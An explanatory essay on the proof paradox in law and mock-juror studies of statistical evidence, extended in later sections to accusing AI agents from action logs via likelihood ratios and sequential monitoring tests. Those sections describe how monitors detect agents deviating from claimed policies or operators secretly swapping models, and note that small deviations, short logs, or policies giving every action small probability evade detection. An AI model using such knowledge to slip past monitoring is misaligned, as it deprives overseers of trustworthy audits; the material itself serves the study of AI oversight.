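# Statistical evidence as proof of wrongdoing, and accusations against AI agents based on the likelihood of their logged actions

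## The bus, the gatecrasher and the prisoner

Naked statistical evidence is a frequency in a group that an accuser offers as the only proof that one member did something. If one company owns 80% of the buses in a town, that figure alone is naked statistical evidence that the company owned the bus in a particular accident. Many lawyers and philosophers hold that no court should find against anyone on such a figure alone, however high it is. Yet courts regularly decide cases on evidence that leaves more room for error, and the rules on how much proof they need look like rules about probability. This conflict is called the proof paradox. Legal scholars have argued over it on and off since the middle of the twentieth century, and philosophers rediscovered it more recently, as Ross recounts in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*.

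A similar question arises outside court when someone accuses an AI agent (a program that chooses and carries out actions on a person's behalf) of wrongdoing because its recorded actions would have been unlikely if it had followed its declared rules.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be before a court may find against the accused. In an ordinary civil case, where one party sues another for money, American lawyers call the standard "preponderance of the evidence" and British lawyers call it "the balance of probabilities". Both mean more likely than not, which lawyers commonly take to mean a probability above 0.5.

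Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. American courts state that standard in words, but researchers have asked judges to give it a number. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), a study of American judges in the journal *Judicature*, reports the results of two earlier surveys. The judges whom Rita Simon and Linda Mahan surveyed around 1970 gave an average of 8.9 out of 10, and federal judges who answered a 1982 questionnaire gave an average of 90.3%. Individual answers varied widely. Roughly a third of Simon and Mahan's judges wanted 100% certainty, while another third would have accepted 80%.

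A figure near 0.9 also follows from the view that convicting an innocent person is about ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one. If it is *k* times as bad and the probability of guilt is *p*, convicting has an expected harm of *k* × (1 − *p*) and acquitting has an expected harm of *p*, so convicting is less harmful only when *p* exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). The paper *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt* traces the 0.90 figure to the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, who preferred acquitting ten guilty people to convicting one innocent person. With *k* = 10, the formula gives 0.91. Shaviro (1989), in *Statistical-Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*, gets 95% from a ratio of nineteen to one. In a civil case, a mistake against either side seems equally bad, so *k* is 1 and the threshold is 0.5.

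Legal probabilism is the view that proving guilt or liability means showing that its probability is above a threshold. Three imaginary cases have become the standard objection to it.

### Three cases and a lawsuit

The bus case in Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971) involves a plaintiff who was negligently run down by a blue bus and is ready to prove that the defendant operates four-fifths of the blue buses in town. Later writers usually simplify the facts. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), the victim is colour-blind, nobody else saw the accident, and 80% of the town's buses belong to the Blue Bus company. The probability that a Blue Bus vehicle hit her is 0.8, well above the civil threshold, but most writers on the case think she should still lose.

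The gatecrasher case comes from the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's 1977 book *The Probable and the Provable*, and Schauer (2021) reprints the passage in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*. A rodeo has 1,000 people in its seats, of whom 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and no one can testify about who climbed the fence. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of admission. The probability that this spectator did not pay is 0.501, just enough to meet the civil standard of proof, but Cohen thought it "manifestly unjust" that the spectator should lose. The same proof would work against everyone in the seats, so the organisers could collect 1,000 admissions when gatecrashers owe them 501. Schauer remarks in a draft book chapter, *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), that a statistician might charge each spectator about half the price of admission. Civil courts,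 however, award everything or nothing, with rare exceptions. Ross retells the story with only 300 paying spectators, and many readers still object to holding the spectator liable, so the discomfort does not depend on Cohen's thin margin.

The criminal example is adapted from one by the legal scholar Charles Nesson. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack and kill the guard. One took no part, and no evidence shows which one. The probability that any given prisoner is guilty is 0.99, higher than the figure most judges attach to proof beyond reasonable doubt. (Nesson's original version had 25 prisoners, one of whom hid in a shed, so the probability was 96%.) Nesson (1979), in *Reasonable Doubt and Permissive Inferences*, held that the criminal standard rules out any "unassisted leap from aggregate likelihood to a conclusion of guilt" in a specific case.

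All three accusers have some evidence that isn't statistical. In the bus case, nobody disputes the injury or the negligence, only whose bus it was. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, therefore says that a case rests on bare statistics when at least one of the things the accuser must establish has only statistical support.

Tribe took the bus example from a real lawsuit. At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour and forced her to the right, into a parked car. She could describe it only as a "great big, long, wide affair". She sued Rapid Transit, the only company licensed to run a bus line on that street. Its timetable had buses leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 and 1:15 for a half-hour trip that included Main Street. The trial judge directed a verdict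 for the company, so the jury never decided the case, and the state's highest court upheld that ruling. Spalding (1945), in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc*, wrote for the court that a private or chartered bus could just as well have used the street. Spalding accepted that perhaps "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" the plaintiff, but held that proof required "actual belief" in the mind of the tribunal. By way of comparison, he wrote that a court could not find that an undescribed new car was not black just because most new cars are coloured.

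The ruling supports less than its fame suggests because, as Tribe pointed out, Smith offered no statistics, only the exclusive licence and the timetable. The legal scholar James Brook concluded that she had simply left one element of her case unproved, since nobody gave evidence on how often other buses used the street. Schauer disagrees in *A Ride on the Blue Bus*, arguing that the opinion as a whole makes it clear that statistics would not have changed the result. The phrase "actual belief" favours Schauer's reading.

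Tribe also argued that such plaintiffs lose because, in a real trial, failing to offer anything better than a market share is itself a reason for doubt. If the plaintiff had no good excuse, a rational judge might put the probability that the defendant's bus was responsible below 0.5, even if the defendant owned 99% of the blue buses. That seems right about many lawsuits, but the imaginary cases are designed to exclude this explanation by stipulating that there is no more evidence to find.

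### The eyewitness and the lottery ticket

This reluctance is puzzling because courts accept eyewitness testimony that is no more reliable. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two scenarios. In one, an eyewitness identifies the bus as a Blue Bus vehicle, and about 70% of such identifications she makes are correct. In the other, there is no witness, but Blue Bus owns about 70% of the buses in the area. Courts will readily find against the company based on the testimony but will typically refuse to do so based on the market share, even though the probability that the company owned the bus is the same in both scenarios. If the civil standard of proof depends only on probability, then either both bodies of evidence meet it or neither does.

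One response is that the courts are wrong. After reviewing the moral arguments for the rule in *Smith*, Shaviro attributed it to "squeamishness" about errors that the numbers make visible. Experiments confirm that people resist bare statistics, but this does not settle whether they are right to. Most writers try to justify the resistance, and Enoch and colleagues divide these attempts into epistemic and practical ones. Epistemic justifications hold that the market share is a worse ground for belief. Practical ones hold that it is just as good a ground, but that courts have other reasons, such as incentives or costs, to treat it differently. Enoch and colleagues predict that a practical justification will probably apply only to the law, whereas an epistemic one should apply wherever people form beliefs.

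The same reluctance seems to appear outside the law. Suppose you hold a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and the draw has taken place but you haven't heard the result. You can be almost certain that your ticket lost, and it would be sensible to bet on it, but most people would deny that you know it. Now suppose your ticket had a one-in-a-thousand chance, and you read in a newspaper that other numbers won. Newspapers sometimes make misprints, so let the remaining chance that you won again be one in a million. Most people would now say that you know you lost, even though the probability is the same as before. Verdicts about liability differ in the same way between the market share and the witness. The parallel doesn't explain the difference by itself, and a court might not need knowledge to decide a case, but it counts against the idea that the reluctance is only a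 habit of lawyers.

The proof paradox concerns sufficiency, which is whether the evidence is enough for a finding. Admissibility is the separate question of whether the court may hear the evidence at all. A judge could let a jury hear the market share alongside a torn ticket and a driver's diary, and still hold that the market share alone could never be enough. Courts often exclude statistical evidence even where it is as probative as individualised evidence, according to Enoch and Fisher in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*. The paradox does not depend on that practice, and it does not concern statistics that help the accused.

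### Whether any evidence is individual

Schauer's chapter attacks the natural reply to the puzzle, which is that testimony is individualised evidence about this bus and this accident, while the market share concerns buses in general. Suppose Smith had testified that she saw the words "Rapid Transit" on the bus. On cross-examination she admits that the night was foggy, the collision had knocked off her glasses, the bus was at least 300 feet away and leaving at thirty miles an hour, and she first mentioned the words after seeing a lawyer. A jury would almost certainly be allowed to weigh this testimony, although it may be much less reliable than the inference from the licence.

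Schauer imagines a blind passenger who testifies that the vehicle was a bus. The passenger infers that it probably was, because most similar sounds they had heard before came from buses. Sight works the same way, though less noticeably. A court that trusts a sighted witness relies on a generalisation about how often people see correctly in such conditions. On this view, individualised evidence is also statistical, even though nobody has written down the statistics.

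Schauer grants that some evidence is more particular than other evidence, but only as a matter of degree. This defeats the natural reply, which appeals to "individualised" evidence, because that word only labels the difference that needs explaining. Enoch and colleagues also warn against mistaking "a new name for the problem for a solution". Schauer's point does not show that there is no difference, however. Trust in the newspaper also rests on a generalisation about newspapers, yet the two lottery tickets still seem different.

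Twenty years later Schauer raised another difficulty, this time for two of the three cases. Courts start with a particular wrongful act and ask whether the defendant committed it. There were 501 separate illicit entries to the rodeo, and the probability that a given spectator made a specified one of them is 1 in 1,000. In the prison yard, a charge of inflicting one particular knife wound would have a probability of 1 in 100. The objection does not apply to Blue Bus, which involved one accident and one bus. It is not decisive against Cohen's rodeo case either, because the organisers want the admission money, and a debt for an unpaid seat hardly depends on when someone climbed the fence. Schauer also gives an example that counts against the objection. A driver enters a highway at nine and leaves it 130 miles away at 10:45, an average of 74 miles an hour where the limit is 65. She was certainly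 speeding, though nobody can say where, and Schauer suspects that most people would let the prosecution go ahead.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

The base rate is how common the wrongdoing is in the group to which the accused belongs, before anyone considers evidence about the particular event. The likelihood ratio measures what such evidence adds: it is the probability of the evidence if the accusation is true, divided by its probability if the accusation is false. Bayes' theorem combines them:

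posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The odds of an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it didn't, so a probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1. The prior odds come from the base rate, and the posterior odds also take the evidence into account.

A taxi example that Schauer borrows from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman shows how the formula works. In a town where 85% of the taxis are green and 15% are blue, a taxi sideswipes a car, and a witness who gets the colour right 80% of the time says it was blue. The prior odds of blue are 15 to 85. The witness would say "blue" with probability 0.8 if the taxi was blue and 0.2 if it was green, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The posterior odds are therefore 60 to 85, a probability of about 0.41, so the taxi was more likely green. Treating the witness's 80% accuracy as an 80% probability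 that the taxi was blue is the base-rate fallacy.

By the same arithmetic, the two bus scenarios give the same probability only if the eyewitness's 70% is the share of her identifications that are correct, with the base rate already included. In the market-share scenario, the 70% is the base rate alone, and there is no observation of the accident to combine it with.

### An agent accused from its log

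An AI agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action it may take in each situation, and its claimed policy is the one the agent or its operator says it follows. Suppose first that an accuser knows only that 99 of the 100 agents in a fleet departed from their claimed policies. An accusation against any one agent in the fleet on that basis is a group charge, with the same structure as the case against a prisoner in the yard.

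Now suppose that the accuser has the agent's log, a record of its actions that nobody can alter without detection. If the recorded actions would be very improbable under the policy the agent claims to follow, and much less improbable under some other policy, the accuser can bring a policy charge, which alleges that the actions did not come from the claimed policy. A likelihood ratio computed from the log supports this charge, so the proof no longer consists of a base rate alone. The ratio may still not show which action deviated from the policy, just as the highway record does not show where the driver was speeding. An accusation that singles out one action is an act charge, and it needs more evidence.

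The literature on the proof paradox is about courts and human defendants, so to judge whether a policy charge can succeed, we have to ask what is wrong with using market share as proof. The log resembles eyewitness testimony about the bus because it records what this agent did, but the step from the log to the accusation relies entirely on probabilities. If numbers alone can never prove wrongdoing, the charge fails however long the log is. But the objection to market share may be that Blue Bus would have owned the same share of the buses whoever caused the accident. In that case, the log may be better evidence, since a compliant agent would probably have left a different one.

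## How mock jurors treat statistical evidence

Lawyers and philosophers based the proof paradox on their own reactions to imaginary cases. Psychologists have since tested versions of the bus case on mock jurors, usually students, who read a summary of a trial and give a verdict. Most share the lawyers' and philosophers' reluctance to rely on bare statistics. They are also reluctant to rely on some evidence that the accident itself left behind, which matters for the case against an AI agent.

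### The bus that killed a dog

The psychologist Gary Wells published the first of these experiments in 1992. In his story, a swerving bus kills a dog belonging to Mrs Prob, who is colour-blind. Only two companies, Blue Bus and Grey Bus, use the road, and she sues Blue Bus. Wells varied the evidence about the bus's colour but kept the probability that it was blue at about 80%.

One group of mock jurors learned that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. Another heard from an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes away, who had recorded a blue bus ten minutes before the accident. In the wording printed in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010), the defence then shows that the attendant writes down the wrong colour 20% of the time. *The Role of Mental Simulation in Causal Decision Making* (Niedermeier, 1999) describes two further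 versions that used tyre tracks.

| Version | Evidence that the bus was blue | Mock jurors who found Blue Bus liable |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic share | Blue Bus accounts for 80% of the traffic | 8.2% |
| Weigh-station record | An attendant who is right 80% of the time recorded a blue bus | 67.1% |
| Tyre tracks | The tracks match 8 of the 10 blue buses and 2 of the 10 grey ones | Fewer than 20% |
| Tyre-track opinion | An official whose method is right 80% of the time believes it was a blue bus | Nearly 70% |

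In all four versions, the mock jurors put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 80%. Psychologists call the gap between these estimates and the verdicts the Wells effect.

Wells concluded that jurors do not simply compare a probability with a threshold. He had told them to decide on the preponderance of the evidence. Even if they had privately required a higher probability, that threshold would have produced the same verdicts in every version of the case. But the probabilities they stated may not have been their real beliefs, which is a weakness in this argument. Tripp points out that participants could easily have copied the figure from the case summary.

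### Evidence that innocence would make false

Wells's own explanation was that jurors use what he called fact-to-evidence reasoning, in which they suppose a possible answer is true and consider what that would mean for the evidence. He proposed that evidence has a real effect on a verdict only if jurors would have to doubt it if they supposed the defendant was innocent. If a grey bus killed the dog, the official who believed it was a blue one is wrong, and the weigh attendant probably wrote down the wrong colour. But Blue Bus still accounts for 80% of the traffic, and the tracks still match eight blue buses and two grey ones. The idea resembles what philosophers call sensitivity, the condition that a person would not have held a belief if it had been false.

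The tyre tracks differ from naked statistical evidence, though, because they would probably have been different if a grey bus had killed the dog. The companies own ten buses each, so if any bus was equally likely to be on the road, the prior odds are even. Eight of the ten blue buses would have left tracks like these, but only two of the ten grey ones, so the likelihood ratio is 4 and the probability of a blue bus is 0.8. More than four in five mock jurors still refused to find Blue Bus liable. Mock jurors are therefore reluctant to rely even on a trace left by the culprit when only a proportion connects it to the defendant.

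An AI agent's log is also a trace of what the accused did, and people may react the same way to an accusation that relies on it. The statement that the logged actions are very improbable under the claimed policy remains true even if the agent complied with that policy, whereas a monitoring program's report that the agent deviated would then be false. Wells's hypothesis predicts that people will give more weight to the report, even if the program reached it by calculating the same improbability. None of the experiments described here tested this prediction in a case about an AI agent.

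### Imagining the other bus

*Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999) tested several rival explanations. According to Tripp's summary, mock jurors accepted a computer program's conclusion that Blue Bus was responsible as readily as a human witness's, which is evidence against the idea that jurors want to rely on another person's belief. Verdicts also did not differ significantly between witnesses who stated a conclusion and witnesses who did not, so jurors did not seem to need somebody to state one for them.

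The best-supported explanation is that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine how the defendant might be innocent. In the original tyre-track version, two real grey buses matched the tracks completely. Niedermeier and colleagues wrote another version in which the tracks partially matched one blue bus and one grey bus, and a test gave an 80% chance that the blue one had made them. With the partial match, 47% of participants found Blue Bus liable, compared with 25% with the complete match. Both groups estimated the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%, but participants found it easier to imagine that a grey bus was guilty when the match was complete.

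This comparison doesn't rule out Wells's hypothesis, which would predict the same difference in verdicts. In the wording that Niedermeier prints, the official in the partial-match version concludes that a blue bus killed the dog, while the official in the complete-match version draws no conclusion. Another experiment by the same team is harder for Wells to explain. It used the partial-match version throughout, but for some participants a defence lawyer asked whether a second bus could have driven over the scene and replaced the culprit's tracks with its own. The official agreed that this was possible, but said that there was no second set of tracks on the dog. Mock jurors who read this exchange were much less willing to rule against Blue Bus, although the official's conclusion had not changed.

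Niedermeier then ran four more experiments with 360 students in all. In each one, students who found it easier to imagine another culprit were less likely to find the defendant liable, though the correlations were modest, between 0.29 and 0.39. The students gave their verdicts before rating how easily they could imagine another culprit, so some may have been justifying their verdicts. One of the experiments replaced the buses with taxis. The tracks matched 100 taxis, 95 of which belonged to the defendant. Students' average estimates of the probability that the defendant was responsible ranged from 86% to 91%, but only about 30% of students found it liable. Whether the other five taxis belonged to one company or to five made no significant difference.

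An earlier experiment by Miller, Turnbull and McFarland, which Niedermeier also describes, is closer to the accusation against an AI agent, because the accuser has only an outcome that would be improbable under the policy the accused claims to have followed. A child who likes only chocolate chip cookies agrees to close his eyes and take whichever cookie he touches first. He comes back with a chocolate chip one. Some participants read that the jar held 1 chocolate chip cookie and 19 oatmeal ones, and others that it held 10 and 190. Participants were more suspicious that the child had peeked when the jar held only one chocolate chip cookie. But a blind choice has a 1-in-20 chance of producing a chocolate chip cookie from either jar. If a child who peeks always gets the cookie he wants, the likelihood ratio in favour of peeking is 20 in both cases. People's suspicion depended on how many innocent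 ways they could picture the outcome happening, not only on how improbable it was.

### Verdicts that move without the probability

In *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*, Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012) looked for things that change verdicts but not probability estimates. They first replicated the Wells effect. In another of their five experiments, they added a witness whose testimony did not help identify the responsible company, which changed mock jurors' verdicts but not their estimates. In a further experiment, they varied how strongly the evidence favoured one company over the other, and both estimates and verdicts changed. The change in probability accounted for the change in verdicts, so jurors do use probability, but they use other things as well.

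Another factor seems to be a view about fairness. Arkes and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that it was unfair to blame Blue Bus when the plaintiff had shown only that its bus probably hit the dog, without proving it. Those who agreed more strongly were more likely to decide for the company. This suggests that many mock jurors understood the number but thought it was the wrong kind of reason to blame the company. However, as with the ratings of imagination, people may have agreed with the statement because it fitted their verdict.

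### The same reluctance about lottery tickets

Surveys about lotteries show that non-philosophers also distinguish high probability from knowledge. In two studies summarised in *Lottery judgments* (Ebert, Smith and Durbach, 2018), Turri and Friedman asked participants what someone can conclude about a lottery ticket from the odds alone. About 90% said the person could not know that the ticket had lost, but about 80% said the person could justifiably believe it.

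If jurors thought a verdict required only a justified belief, these figures would lead us to expect many more verdicts against Blue Bus. The low rates fit better with the idea that jurors want to know who did it. But the odds against a lottery ticket are usually far greater than 4 to 1, and someone might accept a belief at a million to one and reject it at 80%. "Justified" is also ambiguous. Ebert and colleagues discuss the philosopher Jonathan Sutton's suggestion that people who call the belief justified may only mean that the person is justified in thinking the ticket *probably* lost. Mock jurors could likewise accept that a blue bus probably killed the dog but refuse to declare that one did.

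Many philosophers hold that a person can't know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost. Jurors seem less strict. Wright and colleagues, in a follow-up to Wells's work that Ebert and colleagues also report, found that mock jurors became significantly more willing to find liability on statistical evidence when the probability was much higher. Similarly, Niedermeier chose the 95% figure for his taxi experiment because very few students had ruled against the company in trial runs at 80%. Jurors may therefore be reluctant partly because they require a higher probability when the evidence is statistical, rather than because they refuse to accept such evidence at all.

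### A bias or a norm

Ross writes that psychologists have "empirically vindicated" the philosophers' judgments about these cases. These judgments are widespread, but Tripp calls the Wells effect a "grave error in judgment".

Wells's participants gave the right probability and then declined to act on it, so if they made an error, it was not the base-rate fallacy. Better statistics or a lesson in Bayes' theorem would not have changed their verdicts. A critic has to show that they were wrong about what a verdict requires.

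Koehler and Shaviro (1990) argue in *Veridical Verdicts* that base rates are no less probative than other evidence, and that refusing to use them makes wrong verdicts more likely. In a hundred cases like that of Mrs Prob, a court that always decided for Blue Bus would be wrong about 80 times, while one that always decided against it would be wrong about 20 times. Some people object that a court should try to get the particular case right, not the long run. Koehler and Shaviro answer that the long run is only a series of particular cases, so whatever improves accuracy in one must improve it in the other. They expressly set aside every aim of a trial except accuracy, and say that other aims may sometimes justify a loss of accuracy. Their argument therefore implies that jurors' reluctance to rely on statistical evidence makes verdicts less accurate, but it doesn't show that the reluctance is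 irrational.

Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that statistical evidence should be enough for a verdict by itself, even if it cannot give a jury knowledge, because the people whom trials affect would care mainly about accuracy. Papineau (2019), in *The disvalue of knowledge*, goes further, arguing that the concept of knowledge itself is a relic of a bygone age and that concern with it distorts how criminal courts use statistical evidence. Papineau can accept the Wells effect and the lottery survey results, but they don't favor his view over the opposing one, because people who care about knowledge would answer this way whether or not they care about it too much.

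Some of the results look like mistakes. A useless witness should not change a verdict, and a bigger jar of cookies should not make a child look more honest. An official who has reported an 80% chance that the bus was blue adds no information by then saying "it was a blue bus." If jurors' reluctance to rely on statistical evidence came only from reactions like these, it would be a poor basis for a legal rule.

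Careful thought does not seem to remove jurors' reluctance to find Blue Bus liable. In one of Niedermeier's experiments, half of the 60 students learned at the start that they would have to defend their verdicts in front of the group, which is meant to make people consider evidence more thoroughly. Among those who read the complete-match version, 14% of the students who expected to defend their verdicts found Blue Bus liable, compared with 13% of the others. The groups had only about 15 students each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Tripp instead made careful thought harder by having some of 152 students memorise a sequence of seven colours while they judged the case. Her results tentatively support the idea that verdicts come from slow, deliberate reasoning rather than a gut reaction.

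These findings make it reasonable to look for a principle behind jurors' reluctance, but they do not justify the reluctance, because deliberate reasoning can also rest on a bad principle. Ease of imagination cannot be that principle, because rewording a case can change it without changing the strength of the evidence. Wells's hypothesis is a better candidate because it concerns a relation between the evidence and what happened. But it has to explain why a witness's conclusion should count for more than the figures the witness based it on.

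## How a log of actions becomes a likelihood ratio

A single logged action can show that an AI agent broke its claimed policy. If an agent claims to always buy from the cheapest supplier, one order from a more expensive supplier proves the claim false. But some agents claim to choose at random, often for good reasons. Opponents can exploit predictable choices, and random audits deter evasion, as Foster notes in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026).

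Suppose a purchasing agent has two equally good suppliers, A and B, and claims to choose each with probability 0.5 for every order. Its log shows 20 orders, 18 of them to A. The log doesn't contradict the claim, because this policy could produce any sequence of As and Bs. Only an action with zero probability under the claimed policy, such as an order to a third supplier, would disprove the claim, so without one the accuser has to argue from probabilities.

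### Improbable compared with what

The simplest argument is that so many orders to A would be a remarkable coincidence. Under the claimed policy, all 1,048,576 possible sequences of 20 choices are equally likely, and 211 of them contain at least 18 As, so the chance of getting that many is about 0.0002.

That figure cannot support an accusation by itself, because some alternative has to explain the log better. Under the claim, every sequence of 20 choices has the same probability of 1 in 1,048,576, including one with ten As and ten Bs. The log with 18 As is suspicious because a policy that favoured supplier A would have made it much more probable.

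The likelihood ratio measures how much more. The accuser names an alternative policy and takes each logged action in turn, dividing its probability under the alternative by its probability under the claimed policy. If the policies depend on the situation, the accuser uses the probabilities for the situation the agent faced at that moment. The accuser then multiplies the results:

likelihood ratio = q(a₁)/p(a₁) × q(a₂)/p(a₂) × … × q(a₂₀)/p(a₂₀)

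Here *p* is the claimed policy, *q* is the alternative, and a₁ to a₂₀ are the logged actions. If the alternative picks A 90% of the time, each order to A multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each order to B multiplies it by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. For 18 orders to A and 2 to B, the ratio is 1.8¹⁸ × 0.2², or about 1,574.

The probability that the agent deviated also depends on the base rate. If one agent in 100 follows the 90% policy and the others comply, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The posterior odds are then 1,574 to 99, a probability of about 94%. If only one agent in 1,000 follows the 90% policy, the same log gives a probability of about 61%. Among a million agents at that lower base rate, each with 20 logged orders, about 285 of the 1,000 deviating agents would have exactly 18 As, as would about 181 of the 999,000 compliant ones. Both probabilities meet the civil standard of proof, but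 only the 94% exceeds the roughly 90% that judges on average attach to proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The choice of alternative matters as much as the base rate:

| Alternative policy | Likelihood ratio | Probability of deviation if 1 in 100 deviates | Probability of deviation if 1 in 1,000 deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A 60% of the time | 17 | 15% | 2% |
| Picks A 90% of the time | 1,574 | 94% | 61% |
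| Any rate from 0% to 100%, equally weighted | 263 | 73% | 21% |
| Always picks A | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last row is zero because an agent that always picked A could not have placed the two orders to B.

All these figures are valid only if the agent made a fresh random choice for each order. Suppose it instead chose a supplier once a day and sent all of that day's orders there. If it placed 18 orders on Monday and two on Tuesday, the log records only two random choices, one A and one B. The ratio for the 90% policy is then 1.8 × 0.2 = 0.36, which slightly favours the claimed policy. An accuser who didn't know about the daily choice would report a ratio of 1,574.

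### Naming the alternative before reading the log

The 90% alternative matches the log exactly, since 18 is 90% of 20. If the accuser chose it after seeing the log, the ratio of 1,574 exaggerates the evidence. If the log had shown 17 As, the accuser could have alleged an 85% policy instead.

An extreme version of this trick works against any agent. After reading the log, the accuser alleges that the agent followed a secret schedule listing exactly the 20 choices in the log. The log has probability 1 under that schedule, so the ratio is 1,048,576. Every possible log would give the same ratio, including one with ten As and ten Bs. If the accuser had to commit to a schedule beforehand, it would almost certainly not match the log, and the ratio would be zero.

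An accuser who suspects favouritism but doesn't know how strong it is can average the ratios for many alternatives, using weights fixed before anyone reads the log. Giving equal weight to every rate from 0% to 100% reduces the ratio to about 263, because not knowing the rate in advance means including many rates that fit the log badly, such as 20%.

The accuser can also reach 263 by predicting each order from the earlier ones and multiplying the ratios from these predictions. The accuser starts by counting one imaginary order for A and one for B, so the first prediction is 50%. After five As and no Bs, for example, the predicted probability of another A is 6/7. Learning from the log is therefore legitimate as long as the accuser makes each prediction before seeing the choice it concerns.

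### Why false alarms are rare

If an accuser fixes the alternative beforehand, the average ratio across many compliant purchasing agents stays at 1, whatever the base rate and however many orders they place. This is because each order from a compliant agent is equally likely to multiply the ratio by 1.8 or by 0.2, and the average of those numbers is 1.

Suppose the accuser flags an agent as soon as its ratio reaches 1,000 and stops counting there. If more than one compliant agent in 1,000 ever reached that ratio, those agents alone would raise the average ratio across all compliant agents above 1, which is impossible. This rule therefore wrongly flags a compliant agent in at most one run in 1,000 on average. The result, called Ville's inequality, holds for any claimed policy that assigns known probabilities.

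The guarantee holds even if the accuser checks the log after every order. The figure of 0.0002 is valid only if somebody decided in advance to look at exactly 20 orders. An auditor who keeps recalculating such a figure and stops when it looks small enough will eventually reject even a true claim, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues explain in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026).

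If the accuser checks only once, after 20 orders, the false-alarm rate is lower than the guaranteed limit of one in 1,000. With 17 As, the ratio against the 90% policy is only about 175, so it takes at least 18 As for the ratio to pass 1,000. A compliant agent produces that many about once in 5,000 runs. The guarantee also covers every other point at which the accuser might have stopped.

However, the guarantee only limits how many compliant agents the accuser flags, so any share of the flagged agents could still be compliant. If no agent in a fleet ever deviates, every flag is false, even if flags are rare.

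### Sequential tests of a claimed policy

Abraham Wald developed sequential likelihood-ratio tests in the 1940s, and researchers now use them on AI agents. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes one that checks whether an agent still succeeds at a task 90% of the time or has fallen to 80%. A tester who fixed the number of trials beforehand would need about 109, but one who stopped when the evidence was strong enough would need about 52 on average if the agent's success rate was still 90%. *E-valuator* (2025) applies the same idea to the steps of an agent's run, to detect early that the run will fail. If the alternative hypothesis is true, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows faster on average than that of any other statistic with the same kind of guarantee.

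*Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) describes the test that most closely matches the accusation against the purchasing agent. The test multiplies the ratios for an agent's actions, each calculated for the situation in which the agent acted, and raises an alarm when the product crosses a threshold. A monitor who watches several agents needs a higher threshold, because each agent adds another chance of a false alarm. To keep the chance of any false alarm among 100 agents at one in 1,000, the monitor has to raise the threshold from 1,000 to 100,000.

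They also prove an upper limit on the average time to detection. The limit is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average amount each action adds to the logarithm of the ratio. For the purchasing agent with a threshold of 1,000, the limit is about 23 orders if the agent really picks A 90% of the time, and about 354 if it picks A 60% of the time. Small deviations therefore take many more orders to prove, and an agent with a short log may escape detection altogether.

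Gauthier and colleagues tested the method in two simulated games. One was a simple form of soccer on a five-by-four grid, in which an attacker tries to carry a ball past a defender. The claimed policy was an optimal strategy they had computed. The deviating attacker sometimes followed a timid version, which moved towards the goal 90% less often. They varied how often the attacker did this and ran 150 trials at each setting, with a threshold of 20, which allows false alarms in at most 5% of runs. As the theory predicts, halving the deviation made detection take about four times as long.

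They had to adjust the soccer strategy before running this experiment because the optimal strategy gave some moves a probability of exactly zero. A single such move by the deviating attacker would have made the ratio infinite and ended the test, so they gave every move at least a 1% chance. The same adjustment would help a dishonest operator, because no single action can refute a policy that gives every action a small probability.

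In the other game, three predators hunted one prey on a ten-by-ten grid. Each predator was supposed to choose among five moves at random, much as the purchasing agent claims to choose between suppliers. One of them chased the prey part of the time, and the monitor did not know how often. The monitor averaged the ratios for five possible levels of chasing, and detection times again followed the predicted pattern. If the five levels are weighted equally and the correct one is among them, not knowing which is correct reduces the ratio by at most a factor of five.

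These experiments show that the arithmetic works when its assumptions hold. The monitor had the exact probabilities in the claimed policy and observed everything the agent's choices depended on, and the agent's way of deviating did not change over time. An accuser outside a simulation may have none of these advantages.

### Testing a claim without written probabilities

Some claims about an agent's policy do not specify the probability of each action. For instance, a company may say that its service runs a particular language model while secretly running a cheaper one. Nobody can write down in advance how often the genuine model would choose each tool. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) solve this in *AgentProv* by observing a trusted copy of the model.

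Their audit gives the trusted copy and the suspect service the same 20 tasks, 50 times each. In each task the model chooses among tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs with different names. The auditor measures the difference between the two sets of choices, then pools the choices and splits them at random 1,000 times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the service does not behave like the trusted copy. Unlike with a likelihood ratio, the auditor doesn't have to specify an alternative policy, but can't use the test to find out which other policy would explain the choices better.

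Wang and colleagues compared 36 openly available models, and the audit correctly distinguished all 630 pairs. It raised no false alarm when they compared each model with itself. They then gave five models three different hidden instructions each, without changing the models themselves. The audit wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 tests (7%). Two earlier audits that compare the models' written answers, MET and RUT, made this error in 67% and 53% of tests. Fifteen tests are too few to estimate the error rate precisely, but the gap suggests that such instructions affect tool choices less than they affect wording.

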